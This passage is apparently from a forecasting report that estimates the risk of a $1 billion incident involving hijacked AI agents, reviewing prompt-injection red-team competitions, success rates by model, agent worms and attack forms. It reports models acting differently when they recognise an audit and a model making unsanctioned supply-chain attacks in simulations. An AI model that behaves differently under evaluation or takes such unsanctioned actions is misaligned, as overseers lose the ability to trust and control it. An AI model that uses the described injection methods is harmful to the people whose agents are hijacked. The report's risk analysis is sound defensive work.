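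Agents can also share a model, so wording that fools one may work on others, although their tools and instructions also matter. Models now help write many of the connectors too. In Stein's data, the share of new MCP servers with signs of AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Claude Code had helped write 69% of all the assisted servers, though that figure may be too high because the study could detect only assistance that left a label. If Claude Code tends to make a particular security mistake, that mistake could appear in thousands of servers.

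A shared connector can also change after users decide to trust it. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of one MCP registry, found that half of the servers with more than one version had changed their description, packages or network address. In 370 cases, the server had moved to a different host but kept its name. Most of these moves were probably innocent, but someone who took over a popular server could redirect its users in the same way.

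### Whether risk rises in step with use

A more general version of the scaling rule makes the hazard rate proportional to the number of agents in use raised to a power b. If the number of agents in use triples, the hazard rate rises 1.7-fold when b is 0.5, 3-fold when b is 1 and 4.2-fold when b is 1.3.

Wider permissions are one reason to expect b to be above 1. If each agent can do more every year, the number of agents understates the growth in exposure. Shared components are another reason to expect this. To cause a $1 billion loss, a corrupted Codex update would have to cost each user $625 on average if there were 1.6 million users, but only $50 if there were 20 million. Attackers also have more reason to spend months attacking a product with that many users.

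New users of AI agents may have less for an attacker to steal than early users did. Software developers, who often hold keys to their companies' systems, were the first to adopt coding agents. OpenAI said in June that other knowledge workers made up about 20% of Codex users and were growing more than three times as fast, and that they mainly produced work such as reports and spreadsheets. Among its business customers, the number of Codex users in legal work had grown 108-fold since February, compared with 5-fold in engineering. A lawyer's agent may have access to valuable secrets, but it usually cannot publish software or move the firm's money.

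Defences are also improving. The study of remote MCP servers found that 94.6% of those on commercial hosting platforms required users to sign in through a modern authorisation system. Skill marketplaces now scan for malicious code, but the results are hard to trust. According to *Context Matters* (2026), the share of skills reported as suspicious ranges from 6% on one marketplace to 46.8% on another, a gap that is probably due as much to differences between the scanners as to differences between the skills.

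Malicious open-source packages have multiplied much faster than large losses, which suggests a value below 1. The comparison is imperfect because some agents can move money, which few of those packages could do. About 0.7 seems reasonable, with a plausible range of 0.5 to 1.

The number of agents at large organisations might triple in 2027. Growth much above fivefold is unlikely, because 17% of active users at OpenAI's business customers already used Codex by June. Less than a doubling would be surprising after the growth of 2026. If b is 0.7, tripling would multiply the hazard rate by about 2.2 over the year. The plausible range for this multiplier is from 1.4, if the number of agents doubles and b is 0.5, to 5, if the number grows fivefold and b is 1.

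## What red-team tests show about hijacking agents

The growth estimate in the previous section assumes that better defences will keep risk from rising as fast as the number of agents. The most direct evidence about those defences comes from red-team tests, in which people or programs simulate attacks. Almost all the published figures concern prompt injection, so they are little help in estimating the risk from stolen tokens, corrupted plug-ins or infected computers, which account for the largest incidents so far.

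### How a test works

A tester needs an ordinary task, a place where an attacker could plant text, a harmful action and a rule for deciding whether the attack succeeded. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an assistant to check a simulated mailbox for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of one marketing email and uses it to try to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

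Software then checks whether the agent made the harmful tool call. In most scenarios, the attack must also stay hidden from the user, so a language model grades the agent's final reply. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that pass every check.

Requiring the agent's reply to hide the attack lowers the success rate considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts but hid it in only about half of those, so its success rate was 8.5%. The higher figure is the better one for forecasting how often agents do harm. Hidden attacks matter mainly for public attribution, because victims are less likely to trace them.

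AI developers test their own models before release and publish the results in a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks. Much of the outside testing goes through Gray Swan, a company that runs public competitions with cash prizes. Government institutes in Britain and the US have helped design or judge these competitions. They are not fully independent of the developers, since AI companies sponsor them and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the 2026 paper.

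### The competitions of 2025 and 2026

In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated settings. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts and more than 62,000 successes. Participants broke every model on every type of behaviour they targeted. Automated judges assessed the attempts first, and experts from the government institutes reviewed appeals.

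Not all of these successes were hijackings. Any violation of the agent's rules counted as a success, whether it was disclosing a patient's records or writing prohibited content for the person who asked for it. Direct attacks, in which the participant typed to the agent as its user, succeeded 5.7% of the time. Indirect attacks, which plant text in material the agent reads, are closer to the subject of this forecast. They succeeded 27.1% of the time, and 36.8% when the goal was a forbidden action.

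These percentages look inconsistent with the totals, because 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is only 3.4%. The paper probably divides successes by user sessions, and one session can contain many attempts. Anyone who uses an attack success rate in a model needs to check its denominator.

The organisers also selected 4,700 of the best attacks and replayed them against 19 models. A single attack made the model break the rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attacks, the figure was close to 100% for most models.

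The follow-up competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe used only indirect attacks. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that called business tools were easier to hijack (4.8%) than coding agents (2.5%).

The two competitions' success rates, 27.1% and about 3%, are not directly comparable because the second competition used different scenarios, calculated its rate per attempt and required attackers to hide what they had done. Replaying the same attacks on different models gives a better comparison. Of 2,679 successful attacks that the researchers replayed, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Greater ability does not guarantee this kind of improvement, as the correlation between models' scores on a science exam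 and the success rates of attacks on them was weak and not statistically significant.

### Whether rates fell in 2026

Several system cards from 2026 compare an older and a newer model on the same test, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does so twice. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports a result for another model in the same family. Secondary accounts give some of the figures for Anthropic's models. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, covers attacks on coding agents, and *Prompt Injection Robustness* summarises a replay of attacks from the 2025 competition.

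| Newer model | Test | Older model's rate | Newer model's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacker, per attempt | 3.77% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks, per attempt | 3.77% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's selected attacks, within 15 attempts | 27.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 8.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Adaptive attacks on coding, 200 attempts per scenario | 2.09% (Opus 4.8) | 0.41% |
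| Claude Mythos Preview | 19 scenarios from the 2025 competition, per attempt | About 18% (Opus 4.6) | 0.1% |

Hijacking rates have clearly fallen for the best models. VentureBeat reported in March that persistent attackers still got past the defences of Claude Opus 4.6 more than half the time, according to Anthropic's own figures.

How far the success rate of hijacking attempts has fallen is less certain. GPT-6 Astra was 18 times harder to hijack than GPT-5.6 Sol in tests with OpenAI's automated attacker, but only about three times harder with Gray Swan's attacks. OpenAI also trains its models with an automated attacker of this kind, so they may do better on the company's own test than against people who attack differently. Gray Swan's figure therefore seems safer to use.

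Progress has also been uneven. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, concludes that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection. Anthropic reported that the same model had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark but scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use safety tests. Both accounts can be right, because a model can improve on one test and get worse on another.

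The autumn releases continued the trend but added few public numbers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on the outside benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test. It also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

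A company's risk depends on the model it uses. GPT-6 Sol's rate is almost 14 times Astra's, though the two models belong to the same family. Many agents run on older or cheaper models than those in the headlines, so the average agent is probably improving more slowly than the best one.

### Low rates and repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 - p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 - p)^k, so

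P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 - (1 - p)^k

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and an attacker makes 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 - 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. At Astra's rate of 0.21%, it is 88%. Sending 1,000 emails costs almost nothing, so even a very low success rate per attempt can give an attacker good odds.

By the same formula, a success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts corresponds to about 0.6% per attempt, nearly three times the rate in OpenAI's own test. This conversion is rough because Gray Swan averaged over scenarios of unequal difficulty.

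Assuming that attempts are independent is often a mistake, as the results for Claude Opus 4.5 illustrate. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against it in 37 scenarios and succeeded 0.5% of the time. If they had spread the attempts evenly and each had the same chance of success, they would have been expected to break it in about 30 scenarios, but they broke it in only 13. Some scenarios were much harder than others, and in those a thousand more attempts might all have failed.

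Attackers also reuse successful attacks. In the 2026 competition, 63 nearly identical attacks from one participant succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Attacks that had worked against Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Failures are therefore correlated across products as well as across attempts.

When the same messages tend to fool every copy of an agent, a typical attack campaign is less likely to succeed, but a very large incident is more likely. A forecast about $1 billion losses depends on those very large incidents. Suppose, as an extreme case, that one message in 1,000 fools every copy and the other 999 fool none. An attacker who picks a message at random and sends it to 1,000 copies has a 0.1% chance of hijacking any of them, but if the message works, he hijacks all 1,000. If each copy instead had an independent 0.1% chance of being fooled,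 he would have a 63% chance of hijacking at least one. The average number of hijackings is one in both cases.

An attacker also doesn't have to choose attacks at random. He can often buy access to the model his victims use, test attacks in private, and keep only those that work. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again on the same model. For such an attacker, the low success rate in a system card mainly indicates how long it takes to find an attack that works. Once he has one, his chance against each victim could be far higher than 0.1%. However, the attack may fail against agents with different tools and instructions, and the model's provider may notice his testing and close his account.

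### Where tests overstate the risk

Participants in the 2026 competition could read the agent's conversation before writing their attacks, and they knew exactly which tool call they needed. Real attackers usually have to guess, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single-turn attack, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* similarly notes that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a breach at a customer.

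Many tests also leave out protections that customers have. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5's coding and computer-use agents without the extra safeguards it applies in production, and a test of the model alone does not capture OpenAI's monitoring of Astra's tool use.

OpenAI tested approval steps by putting agents into realistic office software with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, then counting unauthorised transactions. GPT-5.6 Sol made one in 38.0% of cases without a policy on when to ask the user for approval, and in 7.4% with it. For Astra, the rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3%. Astra leaked data at about the same rate without the policy (4.3%) as with it (4.5%). Nobody was trying to hijack the agents in this test. A hijacker would try to avoid triggering a request for approval, so the policy may help less against an attacker.

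Even a hijacked agent may not have access to anything worth stealing. *Cypress Failures Are Untrusted Input to the AI Agent Triaging Them* (Mikhalev, 2026) tested an agent that sorts error messages from software tests. One of three open models acted on a note planted in an error message in 156 of 165 runs (95%). That failure rate would be disastrous in a competition, but Mikhalev reports that "the walls held", meaning that the limits around the agent contained the failure.

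A thief also has to turn access into money. In a hypothetical example, 1% of attempts hijack the agent, 5% of hijacked agents can reach something valuable, monitoring and approval steps miss 20% of the thefts that follow, and the thief keeps the proceeds half the time. Multiplying these gives 0.005%, or one profitable theft in 20,000 attempts. The attack success rate is the first of these four factors and the only one that anyone measures regularly.

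### Where tests understate it

The intruders at Binance worked for about five months, while participants in the 2026 competition had three weeks to split among 13 models. Participants also got only one turn per attempt, so they could not mislead an agent gradually over several messages. Their share of a $40,000 prize pool was small compared with a cryptocurrency exchange's reserves. Attackers can also now use their own AI models to do much of the patient work.

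Test environments are simpler than many real ones. The competition let an attacker plant text in only one place, whereas an agent with a mailbox, a browser and a dozen connectors can encounter hostile text in many places during one task. Deployed agents may also have wider permissions than their owners realise. In early 2026, the security company PromptArmor showed that it could extract private data from Anthropic's released product Cowork, despite the product's isolation barriers. VentureBeat reports that this worked on Claude Haiku and on Claude Opus 4.5, the model with the lowest attack success rate in the 2026 competition.

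A published result can go out of date quickly, because adaptive attackers have defeated published defences that had reported no successful attacks at all.

Another problem is that newer models often recognise when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a check of Mythos 5.2's internal activity during alignment audits. In 43% of the transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and this influenced a substantive choice, up from 32% for Opus 5. cheema criticises Anthropic for not estimating how much this awareness changes behaviour or in which direction. The audits did not measure prompt injection, but if a model is more suspicious of strange instructions when it thinks it is being tested, attacks will succeed less often in tests than in real use.

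### Attempts and losses outside the laboratory

Attempted injections are now common. The security company Check Point's detections of indirect prompt injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1% of all prompts it observed, according to a company report cited in SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026).

A rough calculation suggests that most of these detections were not serious attacks. At that rate, an agent that handled 1,000 prompts a day would meet about ten injections a day. If they succeeded as often as the attacks in OpenAI's tests, one would hijack an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol every three days, and one running on Astra every seven weeks. Businesses with thousands of agents would see many hijackings a day. Since few of them report any, most of the detected text was probably crude, harmless or a false alarm, although some successful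 attacks may have gone unnoticed.

There is much less evidence of losses. Tech Times' *AI Agent Security Hits Its Reckoning* (2026) covers a June report by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, and cites the past year's vulnerabilities and supply chain breaches. But the article opens with a February incident in which an attacker used their own bot, not a hijacked one, to exploit a badly configured build system at a security company.

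Cross cites an IBM figure of $5.89 million for the average breach that involves prompt injection. If that is right, about 170 such breaches would total $1 billion. No loss of even $100 million has been publicly attributed mainly to prompt injection. Of the incidents examined earlier, the Cline incident is the most likely to have started with a prompt injection, and it did little direct harm. Binance's account of its far larger loss mentions a compromised AI tool but no injected text.

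### Why there have been so few large losses

Attackers may have had little reason to hijack agents. Until this year, few agents could move money or publish software, and older methods such as phishing still worked well. Alternatively, defences may have stopped the attackers.

The weaker models' vulnerability is evidence that model training is not the main reason large losses haven't occurred. About half of the attacks that Dziemian and colleagues replayed succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier, and Mikhalev's result shows that at least one open model was still very easy to mislead in November. If resistance to injection were the main protection against large losses, companies with vulnerable models should have suffered some by now. The Cline attacker chose a nearly harmless program, which is also consistent with attackers having weak incentives.

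Limits outside the model are a better candidate explanation. They held in Mikhalev's test, and they work even when the model is easy to fool. OpenAI's advice to limit what a manipulated agent can do and Binance's default block on withdrawals by trading agents both take this approach. Attackers' lack of interest cannot explain everything, because criminals were already developing tools for use against agents by August.

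If weak incentives are the main reason losses have been small, losses should rise quickly as agents gain access to more money, and past losses will be a poor guide. If defences are the main reason, losses should stay small as long as companies keep restricting their agents. Weak incentives probably explain somewhat more of the record so far, since agents with valuable access are so new that few of the restrictions on them have faced a determined attacker.

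A fall in attack success rates should therefore reduce the forecast by a much smaller proportion. Suppose prompt injection accounts for a third of the hazard rate and its success rate falls by 80% in a year. The total hazard would fall by about 27%, or by less if attackers made more attempts or turned to stolen tokens. The exponent of 0.7 in the previous section already allows for some improvement in defences, so a forecaster who uses it should subtract less than 27%.

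## The forms a major incident could take

A single hazard rate combines incidents that have little in common. A theft from a cryptocurrency exchange and a regional blackout require different access and appeal to different attackers, so a development that makes one much more likely may hardly affect the other. The forms also differ in how much harm they can do and how easily investigators could tell that an agent was involved.

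The forms overlap. Binance's attackers got in through a malicious coding assignment, and a poisoned plug-in could also lead to a theft. To avoid counting an incident twice, a forecaster can classify it by the step that determined the size of the loss. The Binance incident counts as a theft under this rule because the loss depended on how much the attackers could take from the exchange's wallets.

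### Theft of money or cryptocurrency

Theft is the most direct way to cause a large loss, since an attacker who can transfer a victim's money needs to do nothing else. Cryptocurrency is the most likely target because exchanges keep large sums in wallets connected to the internet, and nobody can reverse a confirmed transfer, whereas a bank often has time to stop a suspicious payment.

Getting authority to move a very large sum at once is the difficult part. Most agents that can spend money control small accounts, and few systems can release $1 billion. Future thefts will probably resemble the one at Binance, with an AI tool helping only at an earlier step. Such thefts would satisfy the broad reading but not the strict one. A theft would satisfy both readings if a company let an agent send payments from its main reserves and attackers hijacked that agent.

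The nearest precedents are the incidents at Binance and Bybit, both since February 2025. The public ledger reveals a cryptocurrency theft within minutes but does not show how the thieves got in. Outsiders would probably never have learned of Binance's AI tool if the company had not mentioned it.

### Mass data theft through a shared agent service

An attacker who steals the access tokens that an agent service stores can enter all its customers' accounts, as in the Salesloft Drift case. Thefts like this can reach many victims but seldom cost each of them much. If attackers robbed 5,000 customers of one service, each would have to lose an average of $200,000 for direct losses to reach $1 billion. Even MOVEit probably fell short of that total. The main obstacle for attackers is therefore turning stolen records into money. Frédéric Rivain of Dashlane, a password manager company, describes one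 way they might do it in Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a newsletter of predictions from former officials and security executives. He expects attackers to take over a trusted provider, perhaps through badly secured connectors, and then use AI to impersonate it in large-scale scams.

Attackers may also sell the passwords they find. Under the model questions, losses caused by the buyers would not count towards the same incident, because the buyers are different attackers.

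A provider can often tell from its logs that someone used stolen tokens, so it could confirm the cause once somebody noticed the theft, but noticing it might take a long time. In the same newsletter, Indus Khaitan of the security company Redblock predicted that the first major attack would be invisible, with keys and tokens leaking out slowly under cover of approved automation.

### A poisoned coding agent or plug-in

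A corrupted coding agent can steal developers' publishing credentials, which attackers then use to corrupt more packages. Coding agents are useful to attackers because developers expect them to read files, run commands and download code. Some of the corrupted packages run in companies' main systems, where the attackers could destroy data or demand ransoms.

An attacker's main constraint is time. The malicious version of Cline was available for eight hours, and developers downloaded it about 4,000 times. A $1 billion loss would have required $250,000 of damage per download. If the downloads had continued at that rate for a month before anyone noticed, about $2,800 per download would have been enough. An attacker with only a few hours needs a much more popular product, or malware that spreads by itself, as Shai-Hulud did.

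Jack Anderson of Palo Alto Networks told Axios that malicious agents would become contributors to open-source projects and use those projects to plant more malicious agents inside companies. Current models seem capable of some of this. In September, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Nobody had hijacked the model, so a real incident of this kind would fall outside both questions. But a hijacker could use the same abilities.

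The agent's role is easier to establish here than in a theft. Researchers can download the poisoned package and read any instructions it contains for agents, as they did with Nx. The losses are harder to add up because they fall on thousands of companies that have little reason to publish them.

### A self-spreading worm

The most damaging worms have spread through flaws in widely used software. The main study of how AI might affect them comes from GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, argue that the main bottleneck is developing what they call an elite exploit. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. An elite one must meet four conditions:

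- it works without any action by the user;
- it lets the attacker run code on the computer from a distance;
- it gives the attacker at least an administrator's privileges;
- it is effective against more than ten million systems.

NotPetya and WannaCry, another 2017 worm, used exploits that hackers had stolen from the US National Security Agency and leaked that April. Both worms appeared within three months of the leak, which suggests that a lack of exploits had been holding their makers back. Individual hackers regularly released worms between 1998 and 2005, when software was easier to attack, so many people might do so again if AI gave them the means.

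GovAI's risk model combines attackers' capability, their willingness to release a worm and the damage it would do. It covers five classes of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable states. Survey respondents estimated that there are between 10,000 and 100,000 individual professional hackers. If AI enabled a quarter of them to develop elite exploits, and each of those hackers had a 1 in 10,000 chance of releasing a worm in a given year, the chance of at least one worm that year would be 22% with 10,000 professional hackers and 92% with 100,000. The 1 in 10,000 figure is invented, but the example shows how much the result depends on quantities that nobody has measured well.

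Damage is almost as uncertain. WannaCry infected about 230,000 computers in seven hours, with infections doubling roughly every 1.2 hours, until a researcher set off a kill switch in its code. Ten more hours of growth at that pace would imply $674 billion in damage. Halstead and Righetti think this is far too high, because victims would disconnect their computers, and a company that has already shut down loses little more from further infections. They use about $150 billion as a rough upper bound, based on scenarios from the insurance market Lloyd's.

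In a pilot survey, 17 to 21 cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) answered each round. One question described a scenario in which a downloadable AI model with no safeguards enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit within three months. In that scenario, the median expert gave a 41% chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026, 3.5 times the estimate without such AI. The median superforecaster gave 15%, three times the estimate without it.

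Those ratios imply starting estimates of about 12% and 5%. There has been one worm on that scale since 2009, or about 6% a year, so the superforecasters' 5% was closer to the historical rate. Respondents did not expect AI to reach this level until around 2030, but they answered before Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos. Halstead and Righetti now think those dates look conservative.

A forecaster cannot simply add these probabilities to the chance of an agent incident. On the broad reading, a worm that attackers write with their own AI would count only if it also hijacked victims' agents, for example by instructing coding assistants to search each infected computer for passwords. Even then, most of the damage would be lost business, which the model questions exclude. In the mildest of the Lloyd's scenarios, a worm costs $85 billion, but direct losses from clean-up and extortion make up only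 about $9 billion of that. At the same ratio, a worm would need to do over $9 billion of damage to cause $1 billion in direct losses.

GovAI's study leaves out worms that rewrite their own code after release. A worm that spread between agents by prompt injection might reword itself for each target, and it would not need an elite exploit. If each hijacked agent sends the malicious text to n others, and each of those obeys with probability p, then

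new hijackings per hijacked agent = n x p

A worm that spreads through messages between agents grows if each infected agent infects more than one other on average, and dies out if it infects fewer than one. Suppose each infected agent messages 200 others. At the success rates in OpenAI's own tests, it would infect an average of 0.42 agents running on GPT-6 Astra, or 5.7 running on GPT-6 Sol. Few agents today can send unsupervised messages to 200 others, which is probably the best protection against this kind of worm. But an attacker who tested messages in advance could raise the success rate well above those in OpenAI's tests.

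Researchers would have copies of a conventional worm within hours and could see whether it sent instructions to AI agents. If the worm consisted only of text, they would have to rely on victims' logs.

### Disruption of infrastructure

An attacker could hijack an agent that manages equipment at a power or water company, or use an office agent to reach the control systems. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, described to Axios the form of attack most specific to agents. In her scenario, attackers manipulate the data an autonomous system relies on, so that it does harm while "acting exactly as designed".

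Very large blackouts are hard to cause this way. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe, estimates that $100 billion in damage would require a blackout of around 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused. The report considers attacks that physically damage critical equipment and attacks that set off a cascading blackout and then keep the power off. Both would require attackers to coordinate many skills against dozens to hundreds of targets, and no single technical skill is the bottleneck. The states most likely to manage this are also the most exposed to retaliation, so they would have little reason to try outside a war.

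GovAI's figures imply a cost of about $143 per person per day. If damage were proportional to disruption, a blackout would have to affect a million people for a week to cause $1 billion in damage, which is 100 times the size of the largest recorded attack. The cost per day probably rises as a blackout continues and food and fuel run out. However, much of that cost would be lost business, so a blackout would have to be much larger than this to qualify.

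Past cyberattacks on power grids have had limited effects. Attacks on Ukraine's grid with the Industroyer malware caused local blackouts that lasted hours, and as of May 2024 no cyberattack had collapsed a whole power system, according to UC Santa Cruz (2024). In *Lights Out*, Johansmeyer (2025) compares such attacks with hurricanes and questions the common fear that a blackout would lead to widespread unrest.

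Shared equipment might make the task easier. Batteries International describes modelling by the security firm Gridlock in which an attack on the batteries that support Texas's grid costs $12 billion to $65 billion. In Britain, compromising around 400 battery units could black out the whole country. As a security firm, Gridlock has an interest in alarming results, but GovAI also considers $10 billion attacks qualitatively easier than $100 billion ones. If one agent or remote management service controlled hundreds of batteries, an attacker would not need to coordinate hundreds of separate intrusions.

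Infrastructure attacks are also the most likely to reach the threshold of 50 deaths. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon cyber official, told Axios that he worries most about hospitals. In February, a ransomware attack closed every clinic in the University of Mississippi's hospital system.

Everyone would notice the disruption, but the agent's role might stay hidden for years. Investigators would have to distinguish a hijacking from an equipment fault or an operator's mistake, and a government that suspected another state might classify the details.

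### What current hacking ability changes

AISI tests whether AI models can carry out an attack from start to finish on simulated networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a range representing a small, weakly defended company, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. By December, two OpenAI models had compromised a much better protected network, Zero Energy, without human help in every completed run. That network had no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The newer model typically took about 15 hours and cost $168 a run, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

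AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what the public could do with the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A company with good monitoring might notice an intruder within 15 hours.

The results matter most for theft and poisoned software, because those attackers often have to move from the first computer they infect to the one with the valuable credentials. Binance's attackers spent weeks on that step. A model that does it in a day could let less patient groups attempt similar thefts and let experienced ones attack several companies at once. The same skill helps an attacker reach a service's stored tokens, but it does not make the stolen records more valuable.

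Zero Energy is weaker evidence about worms, because a route through one network might not work on ten million computers. Other tests suggest that exploits are becoming less of a bottleneck. Halstead and Righetti report that Claude Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos succeeded 181 times. Mythos also wrote an exploit for the operating system FreeBSD that met every condition for an elite exploit except the number of systems affected. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that, in tests on real software and hardware, the model solved 39% of the hard challenges and none in the hardest tier.

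Attackers may not need to discover new flaws. WannaCry and NotPetya both used a flaw that Microsoft had fixed one to two months earlier, because many users had not installed the update. Halstead and Righetti estimate that 90% of users now install updates to popular software within two weeks to three months. In one test, Mythos produced its first exploit for a Windows flaw within 31 minutes of the fix's release.

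GovAI's survey question also assumed a downloadable model without safeguards. The Decoder reported that open models trailed the best closed ones by about seven months on AISI's older company network. If that gap held for harder tasks, open models could match GPT-6 Astra by about mid-2027. AISI cautioned in an earlier comparison that it could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat the most recent jumps.

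On infrastructure attacks, Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Cost is unlikely to deter attackers, since intrusions into 200 networks like Zero Energy would total about $34,000 at $168 each. The attackers would still have to carry out the intrusions at the same time and stop engineers from restoring power, and AISI's ranges do not test either ability.

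All these tests measure what attackers could do with AI they run themselves. The tests are relevant to the forecast because attackers with such AI can reach companies' agents more easily. A hijacked commercial agent would usually still have its provider's safeguards on.

### Ranking the forms

The percentages in the table are rough judgements of how likely the next qualifying incident is to take each form, using the broad reading and a $1 billion threshold. The size ranking is based on the total damage, including lost business, in a plausible worst case.

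| Form | Main bottleneck | Nearest precedent | Visibility of the agent's role | Rank by likelihood | Rank by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of money or cryptocurrency | Authority to move a very large sum | Binance, 2026 | Low unless the victim discloses it | 1 (60%) | 4 |
| Poisoned coding agent or plug-in | Staying undetected long enough | Nx, 2025 | High | 2 (20%) | 3 |
| Mass data theft through a shared service | Turning records into money | Salesloft Drift, 2025 | Medium | 3 (10%) | 5 |
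| Self-spreading worm | Elite exploits, or agents that can message many others | NotPetya, 2017 | High for malware, low for text alone | 4 (7%) | 1 |
| Disruption of infrastructure | Coordinating attacks on many targets | Industroyer attacks in Ukraine | Low | 5 (3%) | 2 |

Cryptocurrency theft is the most likely form because attackers have stolen more than $1 billion twice in under two years, and everything stolen counts as a direct loss. No poisoned coding agent is yet known to have caused a loss that large, but such attacks are frequent, and one payload could lock or wipe thousands of companies' systems. Data theft may be as frequent, but few victims lose enough for it to count as a major incident. Worms and infrastructure attacks are rare, and only some of them would involve a compromised agent.

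On the strict reading, theft would have a smaller lead, because thieves tend to make the final transfer themselves. Data theft with stolen tokens would drop to last place, since the agent takes no action.

Ranking the forms by size almost reverses the order. A worm could do perhaps $150 billion of damage, and a blackout could approach $100 billion if attackers overcame the coordination problem. A poisoned coding agent could cause around $10 billion of damage, judging by NotPetya, which began with a corrupted update. A thief can take only what the victim keeps within reach, and data theft has rarely cost much more than $1 billion. If only direct losses count, theft moves up to second, behind worms.

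The most likely form may therefore account for less of the expected damage than a much less likely one. If a typical qualifying theft cost $3 billion and a typical qualifying worm did $50 billion of damage, thefts would contribute $1.8 billion to the expected damage of the next incident and worms would contribute $3.5 billion.

Several kinds of evidence would change the likelihood ranking. Theft would lose much of its lead if the review of the Binance attack found that the AI tool contributed nothing, or if exchanges began requiring several people to approve every large transfer. Poisoned packages would move closer to first place if one stayed undetected for weeks or caused a documented loss of several hundred million dollars. Data theft would move up if victims of a case like Salesloft Drift reported average direct losses of more than $1 million.

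Worms should rise to second place if a downloadable model produced an exploit that met all four of GovAI's conditions, or if malicious text spread through thousands of agents outside a laboratory. The clearest warnings of an infrastructure incident would be utilities giving agents direct control of equipment, a cyberattack that left a million people without power for a day, or a war between major cyber powers.

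## Published forecasts and how they have fared

The likelihoods in the table above are rough judgements. Other people have published forecasts of similar events, some with probabilities and deadlines, and several of those deadlines have passed. Few of these forecasts are specifically about compromised agents, so a forecaster who wants to use one of their probabilities must work out what else it covers.

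### An expert panel's odds to 2050

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. One question asked for the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster said 70%, and the public's figure was 35%. The superforecasters' answer is a little surprising, because they were much less worried than the experts in GovAI's worm survey.

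LEAP also asked when the event would come if it came at all. Both experts and superforecasters gave a one-in-four chance of it happening by 2031 and an even chance by 2035. Rough unconditional odds follow by multiplication:

P(event by 2031) = P(event by 2050) x P(by 2031, given that it happens by 2050)

For experts, this is about 16% by 2031 (0.62 x 0.25) and 31% by 2035 (0.62 x 0.5). For superforecasters, it is about 18% and 35%.

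These products are only approximate, because the product of two medians can differ from the median of the products. Suppose three forecasters give the event a 90%, 60% and 20% chance of ever happening and, if it does, a 10%, 25% and 50% chance of happening by 2031. The medians are 60% and 25%, which multiply to 15%. But the forecasters' individual products are 9%, 15% and 10%, with a median of 10%. The two figures match if the forecasters who think the event more likely also expect it sooner, but the published medians don't show whether they do.

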